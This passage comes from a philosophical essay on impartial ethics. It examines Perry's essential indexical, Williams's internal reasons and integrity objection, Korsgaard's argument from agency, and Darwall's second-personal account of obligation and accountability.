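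An impartialist can accept all of this, because everyone needs "I" thoughts to act, whatever their ethics. An egoist whose coat is on fire won't beat out the flames until he realises that the coat is his. The professor has to think "now" to get out of his chair, but nobody infers that noon matters more than any other hour. Likewise, needing to think "I" to act doesn't show that I should care more about what happens to me. In Piper's neighbourhood, the thought "That someone is me" works against my interests, because it leads me to carry the bags.

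The example does raise a practical problem. In the supermarket, there was a fact about whose sack had torn. But if twenty neighbours could clear up some garbage equally well, it may be true that someone ought to do it without being true of any particular neighbour that he ought to. An impartial ranking of outcomes won't pick one of them, so they need a rota or a volunteer. An impartialist still has a good reason to want a rota, because otherwise the garbage won't be cleared up.

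Some philosophers think Perry claims too much even about action. Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) denies that, in general, an agent has to take account of how an indexical relates to what it refers to. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, which sides with Perry, quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2013 verdict that "the entire topic is an illusion". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally meant. The impartialist doesn't have to take sides, because if Perry is wrong, an agent can act on an impartial reason without an additional indexical thought.

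### Williams on what can be a reason for someone

Perry assumes that his shopper minded the mess. A shopper who didn't care about sugar on the floor could have thought "I am making a mess" and kept pushing his cart. Bernard Williams's theory implies that such a shopper may have no reason to stop.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams uses the letter *S* for everything in a person that can motivate her. It includes her desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad. On his view, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what is already in *S*.

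This is less restrictive than it sounds. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol, because his desire to drink it rests on a false belief. Deliberation also covers much more than finding means to ends. You might work out how to fit two aims into one day, decide what would count as an entertaining evening, or imagine an outcome vividly enough to lose your desire for it. Nothing in *S* has to be selfish, so someone who cares about strangers has an internal reason to help them.

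Williams's example of an external reason is from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his *S* would lead him to enlist however well he deliberated. His family wouldn't withdraw the claim if they learned this. Williams argues that they are not telling Owen about a reason he has:

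1. If a consideration is a reason, then someone could act for it, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he does intentionally. An external reason is supposed to hold whatever his motives are, so the mere fact that there is one can't explain anything he does.
3. Owen's *belief* that family honour is a reason could explain his enlisting. But if he came to believe it he would be a man whom family honour motivates, and he would then have an internal reason. So we have to look at how he could come to believe it.
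4. A stirring speech from his grandfather might do it, but this is the wrong sort of route for an externalist. Owen has to come to believe it because he is thinking about the matter correctly. So the externalist must say that rational deliberation would motivate Owen to enlist, whatever motives he started with.
5. Deliberation has to start from some motive. If a sound route leads from Owen's present motives to enlisting, his reason was internal all along. If there is no such route, he has nothing to deliberate from.

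When the family implies that Owen is being irrational, Williams calls it bluff. He would say the same about a man who holds the only dose of a painkiller and, even after careful thought, doesn't care at all about the stranger who needs it. Williams thinks it may be sensible to call this man cruel or selfish, but not to say that he is overlooking a reason he has. He writes that "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality".

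Few people are like this man, and Williams warns that we seldom know that someone could not reason from his motives to a given conclusion. When we insist that a patient has a reason to take his medicine even though he says he doesn't care about his health, we often assume that he does care at some level. But Sidgwick and Nagel wanted to show that impartial reasons hold for everyone, and Williams argues against that claim.

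*The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that externalists usually reply in one of two inconclusive ways. Some describe an agent who obviously has a reason despite lacking any motive, but this persuades only people who already find it obvious. Others find a mistake in one argument for internalism, but internalism could still be true. The paper suggests asking instead whether the idea of a sound deliberative route makes sense on its own terms. That seems the right question. If sound deliberation includes giving weight to anyone's pain, the man with the painkiller has an internal reason to hand it over. If it doesn't, we need to know why not, and Williams would be assuming his conclusion if he replied that only desires give things weight.

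王 (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), disputes the last step, arguing that people also acquire motives through conversion, a different psychological process from deliberation. A convert comes to see that some fact about value is a reason, and this belief can then move him without help from a motive he already had. Williams had conceded that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. But the grandfather's speech might convert Owen too, so 王 needs a way to distinguish a conversion in which someone recognizes a reason from one in which he only gains a motive. We do draw such distinctions elsewhere. Someone who learns to hear that a violin is out of tune hasn't deduced it, and we don't conclude that her teacher brainwashed her. But we can check a violin's pitch, and it is much less clear how to check a moral conversion.

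Philosophers disagree even about what Williams was arguing. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* sets out four versions of the standard reading, finds weaknesses in all of them and proposes another. On the reading above, Williams poses a good challenge to externalists, who must explain how someone could come to recognise a reason that none of his motives leads to. But he hasn't shown that they can't explain this. The example of the surprise party that Nate can't know about also already makes it doubtful that every reason must be able to explain an act.

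### Integrity and one thought too many

Williams also had an objection that applies to people who do care about everyone's good. He asked what happens to a person who always acts on that concern. In his example, Jim visits a small South American town and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty inhabitants, picked at random after some protests. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free; otherwise, the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

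A utilitarian must say that Jim obviously should shoot. Williams allowed that shooting might be right but denied that it was obvious, and he thought utilitarians could not explain why it matters to Jim that *he* would be the killer. His wider objection was that utilitarianism deprives people of their integrity. As Korsgaard summarises it, a person's commitments to particular people and projects make her who she is and give her reasons to care about her own life. But a utilitarian must be ready to drop any of these commitments whenever doing so would increase total utility.

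But commitment alone can't justify a project, since a slave trader may be devoted to his business. Some test has to separate the projects that deserve protection from those that don't, and the impartialist will offer his own. Cottingham (2010) argues in *Impartiality and Ethical Formation* that at least one part of life is exempt from the impartialist's test. He thinks each of us is the steward of our own character and talents. If Andrew has a gift for music and Brian has one for painting, neither can develop the other's. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether Andrew should develop Brian's gift instead of his own, and he isn't claiming a privilege at Brian's expense when he practises.

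This comparison leaves out the time it takes to develop a gift, which Andrew could spend earning money for famine relief. Nobody else can develop his talent, but that doesn't show that developing it is worth more than what he could do instead. Cottingham seems right that people need to take charge of their own lives in a way they can't take charge of other people's, but an impartialist can agree, since people usually do badly when they try to run one another's lives.

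In Williams's best-known case against impartial thinking, from a 1976 essay, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Suppose he saves her both because she is his wife and because, in situations like this, it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams says that the man has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped it would be enough for him to think that she was his wife.

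Impartialists mostly reply that they don't want the husband to have the extra thought. R. M. Hare, an English utilitarian, distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we act on acquired dispositions, such as honesty and loyalty to our families. At the critical level, when we have time, we ask impartially which dispositions it would be best for people to have. In an emergency we have little information and are good at making excuses for ourselves, so we do better to rely on our dispositions. On this view, the husband should just save his wife, and the impartial argument explains why it is good that he is disposed to do so.

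Peter Railton's *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality* (1984) describes someone who manages this without switching between levels. When a friend asks Juan why he takes such good care of his wife, Linda, he says that he loves her and that it means a lot to him. He isn't trying to improve the world, but he would live differently if he came to think his way of living was morally indefensible. Philosophers call such a person a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who judges lives by their results but whose commitment to good results serves as a check on his motives.

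Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this misplaces the problem, because the kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions under which they would end it. Linda may be glad that Juan isn't thinking about the general good when he brings her flowers, and still mind that he would leave her if the general good required it. This objection is fair but needs some care, since almost every decent person's love has conditions. Most of us would end a friendship with someone who asked us to help cover up a murder. Juan's case is disturbing because a slightly better outcome elsewhere might be enough to make him leave. Railton could answer that a man who would leave for a small gain isn't really devoted to his wife, and that devotion does more good. That may be true, but then Juan's devotion is secure only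 as long as the prediction that devoted husbands do more good holds true.

*The Alienation Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, also describes a strategy that doesn't need the background check. A utilitarian's concern for everyone's welfare can consist of concern for each particular person, including Linda, rather than for an abstract total. This answers the charge that utilitarians care only about the total, but it doesn't explain why the husband may care *more* about his wife than about the stranger, as she hoped he would.

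Two-level theories also awkwardly separate a person's motivating reason from what justifies the act. The husband's motivating reason is that the woman is his wife, but according to the theory, his act is ultimately justified because the world goes better when husbands are disposed to act that way. He acts well without thinking about that justification. So did Captain Sullenberger, but he would have agreed at once that his landing mattered because lives were at stake, whereas a husband might not agree that his wife's life mattered for the sake of good dispositions. Williams would not have wanted a cleverer justification for the husband. According to *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, he thought moral theories lacked the authority over ordinary ethical experience that was claimed for them.

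### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Korsgaard's argument starts even further inside the agent than Williams's does, but she thinks it leads out to everyone else. Pauer-Studer calls her position constitutive internalism, because she holds that the principles of practical reason are part of what it is to be an agent. If she is right, she can answer Williams without positing external reasons, since anyone who deliberates at all already has what it takes to be moved by morality. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

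1. People are reflective. When you want something, you can notice that you want it, step back, and ask whether this is a reason to act.
2. You can't settle the question by citing another desire, because you can step back from that one as well. You need a principle for choosing among your desires, and you have to regard it as your own.
3. Such principles come from your *practical identity*, a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. You might be a mother, a doctor or a Catholic. A doctor who wonders whether to gossip about a patient has a reason not to, because doctors don't do that.
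4. You could give up most of these identities, but not all of them at once, because you would then have no reasons at all. You need *some* practical identity because you are a reflective creature.
5. So if you treat any of your identities as a source of reasons, you must also value being a creature that needs one. Following Kant, Korsgaard calls this valuing your own humanity.
6. If you value your own humanity, you must value everyone else's.

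Even the move to valuing your own humanity is open to doubt. A stamp collector may value her eyesight only because she needs it to enjoy her stamps. Someone might likewise value her capacity to have reasons only because she needs it to care for her children. Besides, a mother normally thinks she should protect her child because the child matters. If she thought she should do it to keep her identity as a mother, she too would have one thought too many.

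The move from my humanity to yours is harder still. Suppose I accept that my humanity gives me reasons. Consistency requires me to admit that yours gives you reasons too, but it doesn't follow that yours gives *me* any. Each goalkeeper in a football match has a reason to protect his own goal and knows that the other has the same kind of reason, but this gives neither a reason to help the other. Korsgaard accepts this objection. She adds that even if the argument from consistency succeeded, it would show only that I owe it to myself to treat you well, whereas she wants to show that I owe it to you.

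Korsgaard relies on the claim that reasons are public. Her model is Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could ever understand, because nothing would then count as using its words wrongly. She argues that essentially private reasons are impossible too. Having a reason means being under a demand that you can fail to meet, so someone must make the demand and someone must be subject to it, even if both are parts of one person. And I can bind you in any way that I can bind myself. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel that you should give me a reason, such as that you are late. When a student asks to see you and the two of you settle on three o'clock tomorrow, you are making one decision together, rather than each working out separately what suits you and then announcing the result.

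This describes well how people with ordinary goodwill treat each other, but it proves less than Korsgaard needs. Two people haggling over a used car also exchange reasons and understand each other. The buyer sees why the seller wants another thousand dollars but doesn't take it as a reason to pay more. So reasons may be public in the sense that anyone can understand them without being shared in the sense that everyone must act on them. De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard’s Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, agrees that critics have been right to reject the publicity argument, but he finds another in her work, which he calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency. The basic idea of such an argument is that if being an agent is enough to make me matter, it must be enough to make you matter. This argument doesn't rely on Wittgenstein, but an egoist claims only that he matters to himself,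 not that his agency makes him matter.

### Reasons that arise between people

Korsgaard is more persuasive in "The Reasons We Can Share", where she works from examples. Suppose her ambition is to write a book on Kant so good that every ethics class requires it. She divides this ambition into two thoughts, that someone should write such a book and that she wants to be the one who does. These resemble the thoughts about the garbage, except that here the "I" is also part of a wish. She denies that this wish gives her a reason. If it did, she would have a reason to stop a rival from finishing the book first, which she thinks would be a perversion of ambition. Love works the same way. You want someone to make your darling happy, and you very much want to be that person, but if you try to prevent anyone else from doing it, something has gone wrong with your love.

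Nagel had said that your ambitions give you reasons to act but give me hardly any. Korsgaard replies that people can usually say what they find good in their projects. A mountaineer can describe the views and what it is like to overcome her fear, and I could come to see the point of climbing. I needn't decide that climbing is valuable in itself before I help her, because I help out of respect for her as a person. This respect doesn't oblige me to promote everybody's ambitions, which nobody could do, but I have a reason to help someone nearby who needs my help with his.

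Korsgaard also has a strong argument based on the victim's grounds for complaint. Nagel classed the reason not to twist a child's arm as agent-relative, meaning that it belongs to the person who would do the twisting. Korsgaard points out that your reason to climb Kilimanjaro also belongs to you, and I have no grounds for complaint if you ignore it. If your reason not to hurt me belonged to you in the same way, I would have no grounds for complaint if you hurt me. I plainly would have grounds, so the reason must belong to both of us.

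This leads her to ask what the twenty prisoners want Jim to do, which is a better question than the utilitarian's or Williams's. If the oldest steps forward, asks Jim to shoot him and forgives him in advance, Jim is no longer simply using him as a tool. If they are all pacifists who would rather die than have an innocent man kill for them, and they ask Jim to go home and tell people what happened, refusing is much easier to imagine. Each of Jim's choices leads to the same number of deaths in both versions. A theory that considers only outcomes can count the prisoners' wishes as preferences, but it has trouble explaining why their permission should make such a difference.

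The examples all involve people who already recognise each other as people. Korsgaard acknowledges this when she writes that recognising someone as a person isn't exactly a reason to treat him in a certain way, but underlies the possibility of having reasons at all. That is plausible, but it means that the relation between people accounts for much of what she had attributed to the agent's own reflection. Darwall concludes that nobody can ground morality in the first-person standpoint alone.

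### What impartial ethics could survive

Perry's view, if right, does not weaken impartial ethics. An agent who accepts an impartial reason needs to know that she is the one who can act on it, just as she needs to know what time it is.

Williams's view of reasons would force impartialists to stop saying that everyone has a reason to relieve a stranger's pain, but only if people who deliberate soundly can end up not caring about strangers. Even then, impartialists could say, like Foot, that it is wrong not to relieve the pain, and most people would still have the reason, because most people care at least a little. The integrity objection threatens theories on which your own projects never count for more than anyone else's, but not Parfit's position, which lets you give your own projects extra weight.

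Korsgaard's argument is more dangerous to impartial ethics if only half of it works. If it all works, everyone has reason to value everyone's humanity. That conclusion is impartial but not utilitarian, since she denies that we can add up what is good for different people. But suppose she is right that my reasons come from valuing my own humanity, and wrong that this commits me to valuing yours. Then a stranger's pain would give me a reason to act only if caring about strangers happened to be part of who I take myself to be, and impartial ethics would give no reasons to anyone for whom it wasn't.

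## Darwall's second-personal account of obligation

If I hurt you, you have grounds for complaint, but as Korsgaard pointed out, you have none if I give up my plan to climb Kilimanjaro. Darwall thinks that having an obligation always means being answerable to someone in this way. In his view, nobody can explain this answerability by looking at the world impartially or by reflecting on what it takes to be an agent. He set out his account in his 2006 book, *The Second-Person Standpoint*, and often introduces it with a case in which one person is standing on another's foot.

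### Three reasons to move

Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by letting him see that it hurts. If he feels sympathy, he will want your pain to stop and will think of it as a bad thing that there is some reason to end. Darwall thinks the man's sympathy makes him aware of a reason that already existed for anyone who could end the pain. The man has this reason because he is so well placed to end it. You needn't say anything, since he might just notice you wince.

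He might instead move because he accepts a universal rule against standing on people's feet. This reason is agent-relative, because the rule requires him to keep his own feet off other people's, not to minimize the total number of sore feet. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, illustrates the difference with a case about interfering in people's choices. B will interfere with C unless B is shocked by seeing you interfere with A in exactly the same way. One interference will happen whatever you do, so the badness of interference gives you no more reason to leave A alone than to interfere, but a rule against interfering does give you a reason to leave A alone.

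Someone can take such a rule very seriously and still think he is accountable to nobody for following it, not even to God. If he accidentally steps on your foot, he will think he has made a mistake, much as he would after an error in logic. Logic places requirements on us, but you have no standing to demand that a stranger stop contradicting herself. You would have that standing if the two of you were trying to work something out together, but Darwall thinks it would come from that shared task, not from logic alone.

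You could also tell the man to get off your foot. If he accepts that you have the authority to demand this, he must accept that you can complain if he stays there. He now has what Darwall calls a **second-personal reason**, which exists only because someone has the authority to make the demand and to hold him accountable. Your pain, by contrast, would be a reason for him to move even if nobody could demand anything of anybody. The man who merely follows the rule may move just as fast, but Darwall thinks he isn't respecting you as a person, because he doesn't recognise that you are entitled to demand anything of him.

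The man has this reason even if nobody says "Get off." According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Darwall doesn't tie every second-personal reason to an actual demand, though it is very tempting to read him that way. Some demands are in force without anyone making them, so people must keep off your feet even while you are asleep.

You can make the demand as the person whose foot it is, or as a member of a moral community whose members hold one another to such demands. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Darwall calls these individual and representative authority. He illustrates them with the two cases against O. J. Simpson, in which the people of California brought the criminal case and Nicole Brown Simpson's estate and Ronald Goldman's parents brought the civil one. Any passenger who sees what happened to your foot can blame the man, but only you can forgive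 him. So Darwall's account covers not only directed duties but also obligations you owe to no one in particular, as long as people in general may hold you to them.

### A circle of four concepts

Darwall defines a second-personal reason by means of three other concepts, and he defines each of those by means of the rest. With A for the person who makes the demand and B for the person who receives it, the definitions come to this:

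- **Practical authority.** A has practical authority over B if and only if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for doing so.
- **Responsibility to someone.** B is responsible to A if and only if A has the authority to make some valid demand on B, which gives B a second-personal reason to comply.
- **Valid claim or demand.** A's demand on B is valid if it falls within A's practical authority over B. B then has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to A for complying.
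- **Second-personal reason.** B's reason is second-personal if it consists in, or comes from, a valid demand by someone with practical authority over B, and B is accountable for complying.

These definitions are circular, so they won't help anyone who lacks all four concepts. Darwall thinks the four can't be derived from concepts outside the circle. "Debt" and "creditor" are similar, since you can't explain what a creditor is without saying that somebody owes her something. Giving an order also isn't enough to create a second-personal reason. The Notre Dame reviewer imagines a sergeant in the Red Army giving orders to a private in the White Army. The private has heard a demand, but he has no second-personal reason to obey it, because the sergeant has no authority over him.

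Darwall's most important thesis for impartial ethics is that premises containing none of these concepts can't entail a conclusion that contains one. You might argue that your foot hurts, that pain is bad no matter whose it is, that the man could easily move, and that he therefore has most reason to move. None of this entails that he is answerable to you if he doesn't. The man who follows his rule about feet and answers to nobody could accept every premise and reject that conclusion without contradicting himself. A utilitarian could make the argument valid by adding that people have the authority to demand whatever would do the most good, but this premise is itself about authority, and she would need to defend it.

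Darwall traces the distinction between reasons and demands to Francisco Suárez, an early seventeenth-century philosopher who contrasted law with counsel. Thomas Hobbes drew a similar line between command and counsel, and people still draw it when they say they aren't telling you what to do, only giving you advice. You can ignore even very good advice without disobeying anyone.

Darwall (2017) offers a further argument in a later lecture, *What Are Moral Reasons?*. He imagines two people who agree that moral reasons always most favour the act with the best consequences. One of them, an act consequentialist, thinks it is always wrong to do anything else. The other follows Samuel Scheffler and thinks you may choose not to do the best act when it would require a great sacrifice from you. If "obligatory" meant only "what moral reasons most favour", they would have nothing to disagree about. They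 plainly do disagree, and Darwall thinks they disagree about what people are to blame for. This is good evidence that being obligatory and being most favoured by moral reasons are different concepts, but it doesn't show that they apply to different acts. Darwall himself expects that whatever we are obligated to do will also be what moral reasons most favour.

The best-known statement of the link between obligation and accountability comes from John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian. He wrote that we don't call an act wrong unless we think the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by the law, other people's opinion or their own conscience. He described duty as something that others may exact from a person "as one exacts a debt". Darwall adopts this view, though he finds "punishment" too strong a word for many cases.

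### Strawson's Point

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the name **reactive attitudes** to resentment, indignation and guilt, which are attitudes we take towards people we treat as responsible for what they do. He was arguing partly against philosophers who defended blame and punishment by pointing to their good effects on behaviour. Strawson replied that these effects are the wrong sort of reason for the practices as we understand them. Darwall calls this Strawson's Point, and much of his case against basing obligation on good outcomes depends on it.

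To blame someone, you need grounds for thinking that he has failed to do what others could rightly demand. The benefits of blaming him don't give you such grounds. Suppose passengers would take much more care over one another's feet if you loudly blamed a man who had never been near yours. You would have a reason to make a show of blaming him, but he still wouldn't be to blame, and you could hardly resent him on those grounds. Darwall notes that belief is similar, since you can't reason your way to a belief from the benefits of holding it, however large, and need evidence that it is true.

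Darwall uses the same point against Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. According to Raz, the normal way to justify someone's authority over you is to show that you would better follow the reasons you already have if you treated her directives as authoritative. Darwall replies that this shows only that it would be desirable to treat her as an authority. If your neighbour is very good with money, you might become richer by doing whatever she says with yours, but she would still have no right to demand an account of your spending.

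Some retributivists have the same problem as utilitarians. They justify punishment by saying that a crime and its punishment together make a more fitting whole than a crime that goes unpunished. Darwall objects that even if this is true, it doesn't give anybody the authority to punish. He prefers Adam Smith's account of resentment. Smith thought that when we resent an injury, we chiefly want the person who did it to realise that we didn't deserve such treatment, and a person can suffer a good deal without realising this.

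Under Strawson's Point, consequences can still help to explain what we may demand. Being stood on hurts, and this is surely a large part of why people may tell others to keep off their feet. Darwall objects to inferring somebody's authority to blame directly from the good that blame would do.

This is a problem for the indirect utilitarian who defended the husband's devotion to his wife by its good results. She can say that the world goes better when people treat one another as answerable, and she may well be right. Darwall would say that her argument gives us a reason to encourage the practice but doesn't yet show that anyone in it is really answerable to anyone else.

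### Advice, demands and Nagel

Darwall thinks that Nagel's impersonal standpoint gives an incomplete account of cases like that of T.N. and his gouty toes. As Pauer-Studer reports the criticism, if you point out an agent-neutral reason to somebody, you claim authority only over his beliefs about what there is reason to do and make no claim on his will.

Nagel could fairly object that he never considered these beliefs idle, since he held that they have motivational content. But Darwall can grant that they move people, because good advice does too. His complaint concerns whether someone who isn't moved has wronged you. A person who ignores your good advice may be foolish, but he hasn't wronged you by ignoring it.

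Nagel and Darwall also read resentment differently. For Nagel, someone who resents being hurt thinks the other person had a reason to stop. That seems too weak to explain resentment, since we don't resent a man for overlooking an excellent reason to change his electricity supplier. We resent people for ignoring something we think they owe us, which is closer to Darwall's account.

Another of Darwall's examples is about broccoli. The parents of a small child can properly decide what she eats by considering her welfare. They should take account of how much she will hate the broccoli, but her refusal needn't carry weight of its own. Decades later she visits home, and they urge her, over her protests, to eat her greens. They have taken into account how much she values making her own decisions, and how this contributes to her happiness, and concluded that she will still be better off if they nag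 her into it. Darwall says that they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that even if they were right, they would be failing to respect her authority to make such choices for herself.

She can object by trying to convince them that she would be better off choosing for herself, in which case she offers them an agent-neutral reason. Or she can demand that they stop interfering. Darwall thinks this demand gives them a reason that her welfare could never give them, however large a part of her welfare her autonomy might be.

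Darwall contrasts the daughter's demand with testimony. If a witness tells you that the bridge is closed, her word gives you a reason to believe it, but you can discount it if you learn that she is unreliable. So reasons to believe what people tell us depend in the end on how things are, not on any relation between us and them. The daughter's demand doesn't depend on her reliability, and her parents can't set it aside by showing that she has a poor record on nutrition.

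If Darwall is right, he can also address Nagel's puzzle over why your reason not to twist a child's arm isn't equally a reason to stop others from doing it. On his view, such reasons are agent-relative because they come from the claims people have on one another, and the child's claim on you is that *you* leave his arm alone. He has the same claim on everyone else, but he hasn't authorised you to violate his claim on you to stop others from violating his claims on them.

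### The naive practical reasoner

Darwall disagrees just as firmly with Korsgaard's claim that acting for reasons already commits us to valuing everyone's humanity. He describes an agent who acts for reasons without this commitment.

Darwall describes an agent he calls the **naive practical reasoner**, whose way of thinking he borrows from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). She considers the possible outcomes of what she might do and how good each would be. She works out which ones she can bring about and what she would have to give up, and then does whatever will have the best result. Her desires give her a view of which outcomes are good, much as her eyes give her a view of what is in front of her.

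She would wade into Singer's pond because it is better if the child lives, and she would give you her medicine if you were in pain. But she would never think that the child had a claim on her, or that anyone could hold her accountable for walking past. She also lacks what Kant called autonomy of the will, which on Darwall's reading is the capacity to act on principles whose authority doesn't depend on the value of any outcome or act. If such a person is possible, someone can act for reasons without being committed to autonomy, and so without being committed to the moral law that Kant and Korsgaard hoped to derive from it.

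Darwall thinks we discover that we are unlike the naive practical reasoner when someone makes a demand on us. If you tell me to get off your foot, you assume that accepting your authority can lead me to do it, whatever I think about the value of the result. I have to assume the same even to consider whether your demand is valid. The naive practical reasoner couldn't make sense of this, and would hear "Get off my foot" only as information about where there is pain she could relieve.

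Darwall makes a related criticism of one of Kant's examples. A prince orders a man, on pain of execution, to give false evidence against an honourable person. Kant thought the man would have to admit that he could refuse, however much he loved his life, and that he would know he could because he knew he ought to. Darwall replies that from the man's own standpoint alone, refusing is only one of his options. Darwall thinks the man must refuse only if others can hold him accountable for lying, and they can't sensibly do that unless he can see for himself that he has to refuse. Pauer-Studer suspects that Darwall has assumed that the man ought to refuse, rather than shown it.

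The Notre Dame reviewer thinks Darwall has given reasons to doubt the Kantian project but hasn't refuted it, since many Kantians will deny that anybody could reason as the naive practical reasoner does. The naive reasoner is still a useful example because she is so close to the agent that strict impartialists admire. She has no idea of owing something to someone, though Darwall doesn't call her irrational or say that her reasons are unreal.

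### From a demand to equal standing

This leaves open who has authority over whom. Slave owners, kings and duellists have made demands and held people to account, and someone could accept everything above while believing that all authority belongs to God. In his most ambitious argument, Darwall claims that anyone who makes any demand is committed to regarding the other person as fundamentally an equal.

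Darwall takes part of his argument from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist who thought that our obligations come from God's commands. Pufendorf saw that fear of God's punishments couldn't by itself put anyone under an obligation, because fear only pressures people to act. Someone who has an obligation must be able to admit that he would deserve punishment if he broke it. Darwall's version, which he calls Pufendorf's Point, is that you can place someone under an obligation only if she can recognise your authority and hold herself to what you demand.

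If you hold me responsible for getting off your foot, you must think that I can see why I should, at least once you have pointed it out. Most reasons don't require this. I may have a reason to take my medication even if nothing could ever get me to see it, because the reason depends only on whether the medication would do me good. You can ask me to trust you without explaining why I should take it.

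The other part comes from Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who wrote about a century after Pufendorf. Fichte held that when one person calls on another to act (a *summons*), each must treat the other as free and rational. Neither can recognise the other unless the recognition is mutual. Khurana finds reciprocity and equality in the structure of such an address. Fichte's Point, as Darwall uses it, is that anyone who makes a demand presupposes an authority she shares with the person she addresses.

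Darwall deliberately tries this out on a case that looks as unequal as possible, a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The sergeant presupposes that she has the authority to give the order, that the order gives the private a reason he didn't have before, and that he is answerable to her for obeying. Dall'Agnol (2006), in *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, an interview with Darwall, has him list the same three presuppositions for claims and demands in general.
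2. Since she holds him responsible, she must think he would be to blame if he disobeyed without an excuse. To blame him is to think "You are to blame, and you should be able to see it", and this is more than being annoyed with him.
3. So she must suppose that he can obey *because* he recognises the order as valid, and that he can blame himself if he doesn't. This is Pufendorf's Point.
4. If he blamed himself, he would be making the demand of himself. She therefore has to grant him the authority to do that. He can't give her orders, but he shares with her the authority to hold him to this one.
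5. Suppose she sees signs of disobedience and reminds him that she can put him in detention. She regards this as fair notice of a penalty. If someone without her authority threatened him with the same detention, she would have to call it coercion.
6. She needs this distinction, because otherwise her order would be no more than a threat. But she can draw it only if she thinks that bare coercion would violate some standing of his.
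7. He doesn't have this standing because of his rank. He has it because he can make demands, understand them and answer for himself, an ability that Darwall calls *second-personal competence*. She has the same ability, and so has everyone else who can take part in holding people to account. At this level they are all equals, which is what Fichte's Point comes to.

Darwall concludes that the sergeant can have special authority over the private, but only if she could justify it to him in a way that respects his equal standing. The same condition applies to any other special authority. From there Darwall moves to a contractualist theory like T. M. Scanlon's, on which people may demand compliance with principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

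The distinction between an order and a threat is the most secure part of this account. Armies, courts and parents all depend on it, and someone who gives orders without caring about the difference has stopped claiming any authority. Critics have attacked nearly every other step, especially the jump from the private's authority over himself to an authority that he and the sergeant share.

Even if every step of Darwall's argument holds, it establishes only what people who make demands have to presuppose, and he accepts that this could be false. The Notre Dame reviewer mentions duelling, in which one man demands satisfaction of another for an insult. Duelling looks like a practice of demands and accountability, yet we can dismiss the charge of being ungentlemanly, and someone might dismiss morality in the same way. Darwall answers that the leading theories of what reasons are can accommodate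 second-personal reasons as easily as any others, so there is no special ground for doubting them. This doesn't prove that they exist, but nobody has proved that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason either.

The equality Darwall argues for is itself a kind of impartiality. If he is right, nobody's claims count for more because of who she is, and he tells Dall'Agnol that we should settle what to demand of one another from a perspective that is impartial between us as equal persons. So he denies that obligation comes from an impartial view of outcomes, but his account still includes an impartial community whose members can all make demands.

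### What a utilitarian can still say

Darwall accepts agent-neutral reasons. He says his children's welfare gives everyone, including strangers, a reason to promote it. He has further reasons of his own, because parents have a duty to provide for their children and because his children matter so much to him.

Darwall also allows that utilitarianism might be true. When Dall'Agnol asks him about it, he sketches an argument for a form of rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules whose acceptance would do the most good. The argument would begin with the premises that we have equal authority to make claims on one another and that each of us may claim equal attention to our preferences. He doesn't say he finds it convincing, but it has the right sort of premises because it starts from what people may demand.

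He suspects that something like this explains why many utilitarians stopped measuring pleasure and began to count preferences. The change is hard to defend as a theory of welfare, since people often want things that won't benefit them, such as a healthy planet long after they are dead. It makes more sense if the underlying thought was that everyone should have something like a vote.

Dall'Agnol objects that equals might just as well agree to make no demands and let everyone look after himself. Darwall admits that someone could argue for this. But he replies that we are all vulnerable, and he thinks that if we had to settle our demands without knowing who would have special advantages, we couldn't sensibly leave ourselves at one another's mercy. He explains duties to help people in need the same way. If you must give a stranger your medicine, it is because people could reasonably insist on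 such help from one another. He thinks benevolence has a significant place in ethics, but he can't see how it alone could be a source of obligation.

Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, is harder to reconcile with Darwall's account, though he tells Marshall that he can't rule it out on conceptual grounds. An act utilitarian who says it is wrong to do less than the best must also say that we are to blame whenever we do so without an excuse. Most utilitarians are reluctant to say this about someone who spends an evening at the cinema when she could have been raising money for famine relief. Darwall thinks this reluctance pushed Mill, and later Parfit, towards judging acts by rules.

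A *scalar* utilitarian avoids the difficulty because she ranks acts as better or worse by their results, without saying that any of them are obligatory. Darwall has little to say against her reasons. But since she recognizes no duties, she has to give up the idea that some good deeds go beyond duty. The objection that utilitarianism demands too much also doesn't apply to her theory, because it makes no demands.

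### Blame and sufficient reason

Darwall has kept the main thesis in his later work but drawn stronger conclusions from it. In the 2017 lecture he puts the link in terms of blame, saying that an act is wrong if and only if it is the kind of act a person would be to blame for doing without an adequate excuse. He does not claim that wrong acts are always blameworthy, because people sometimes have excuses.

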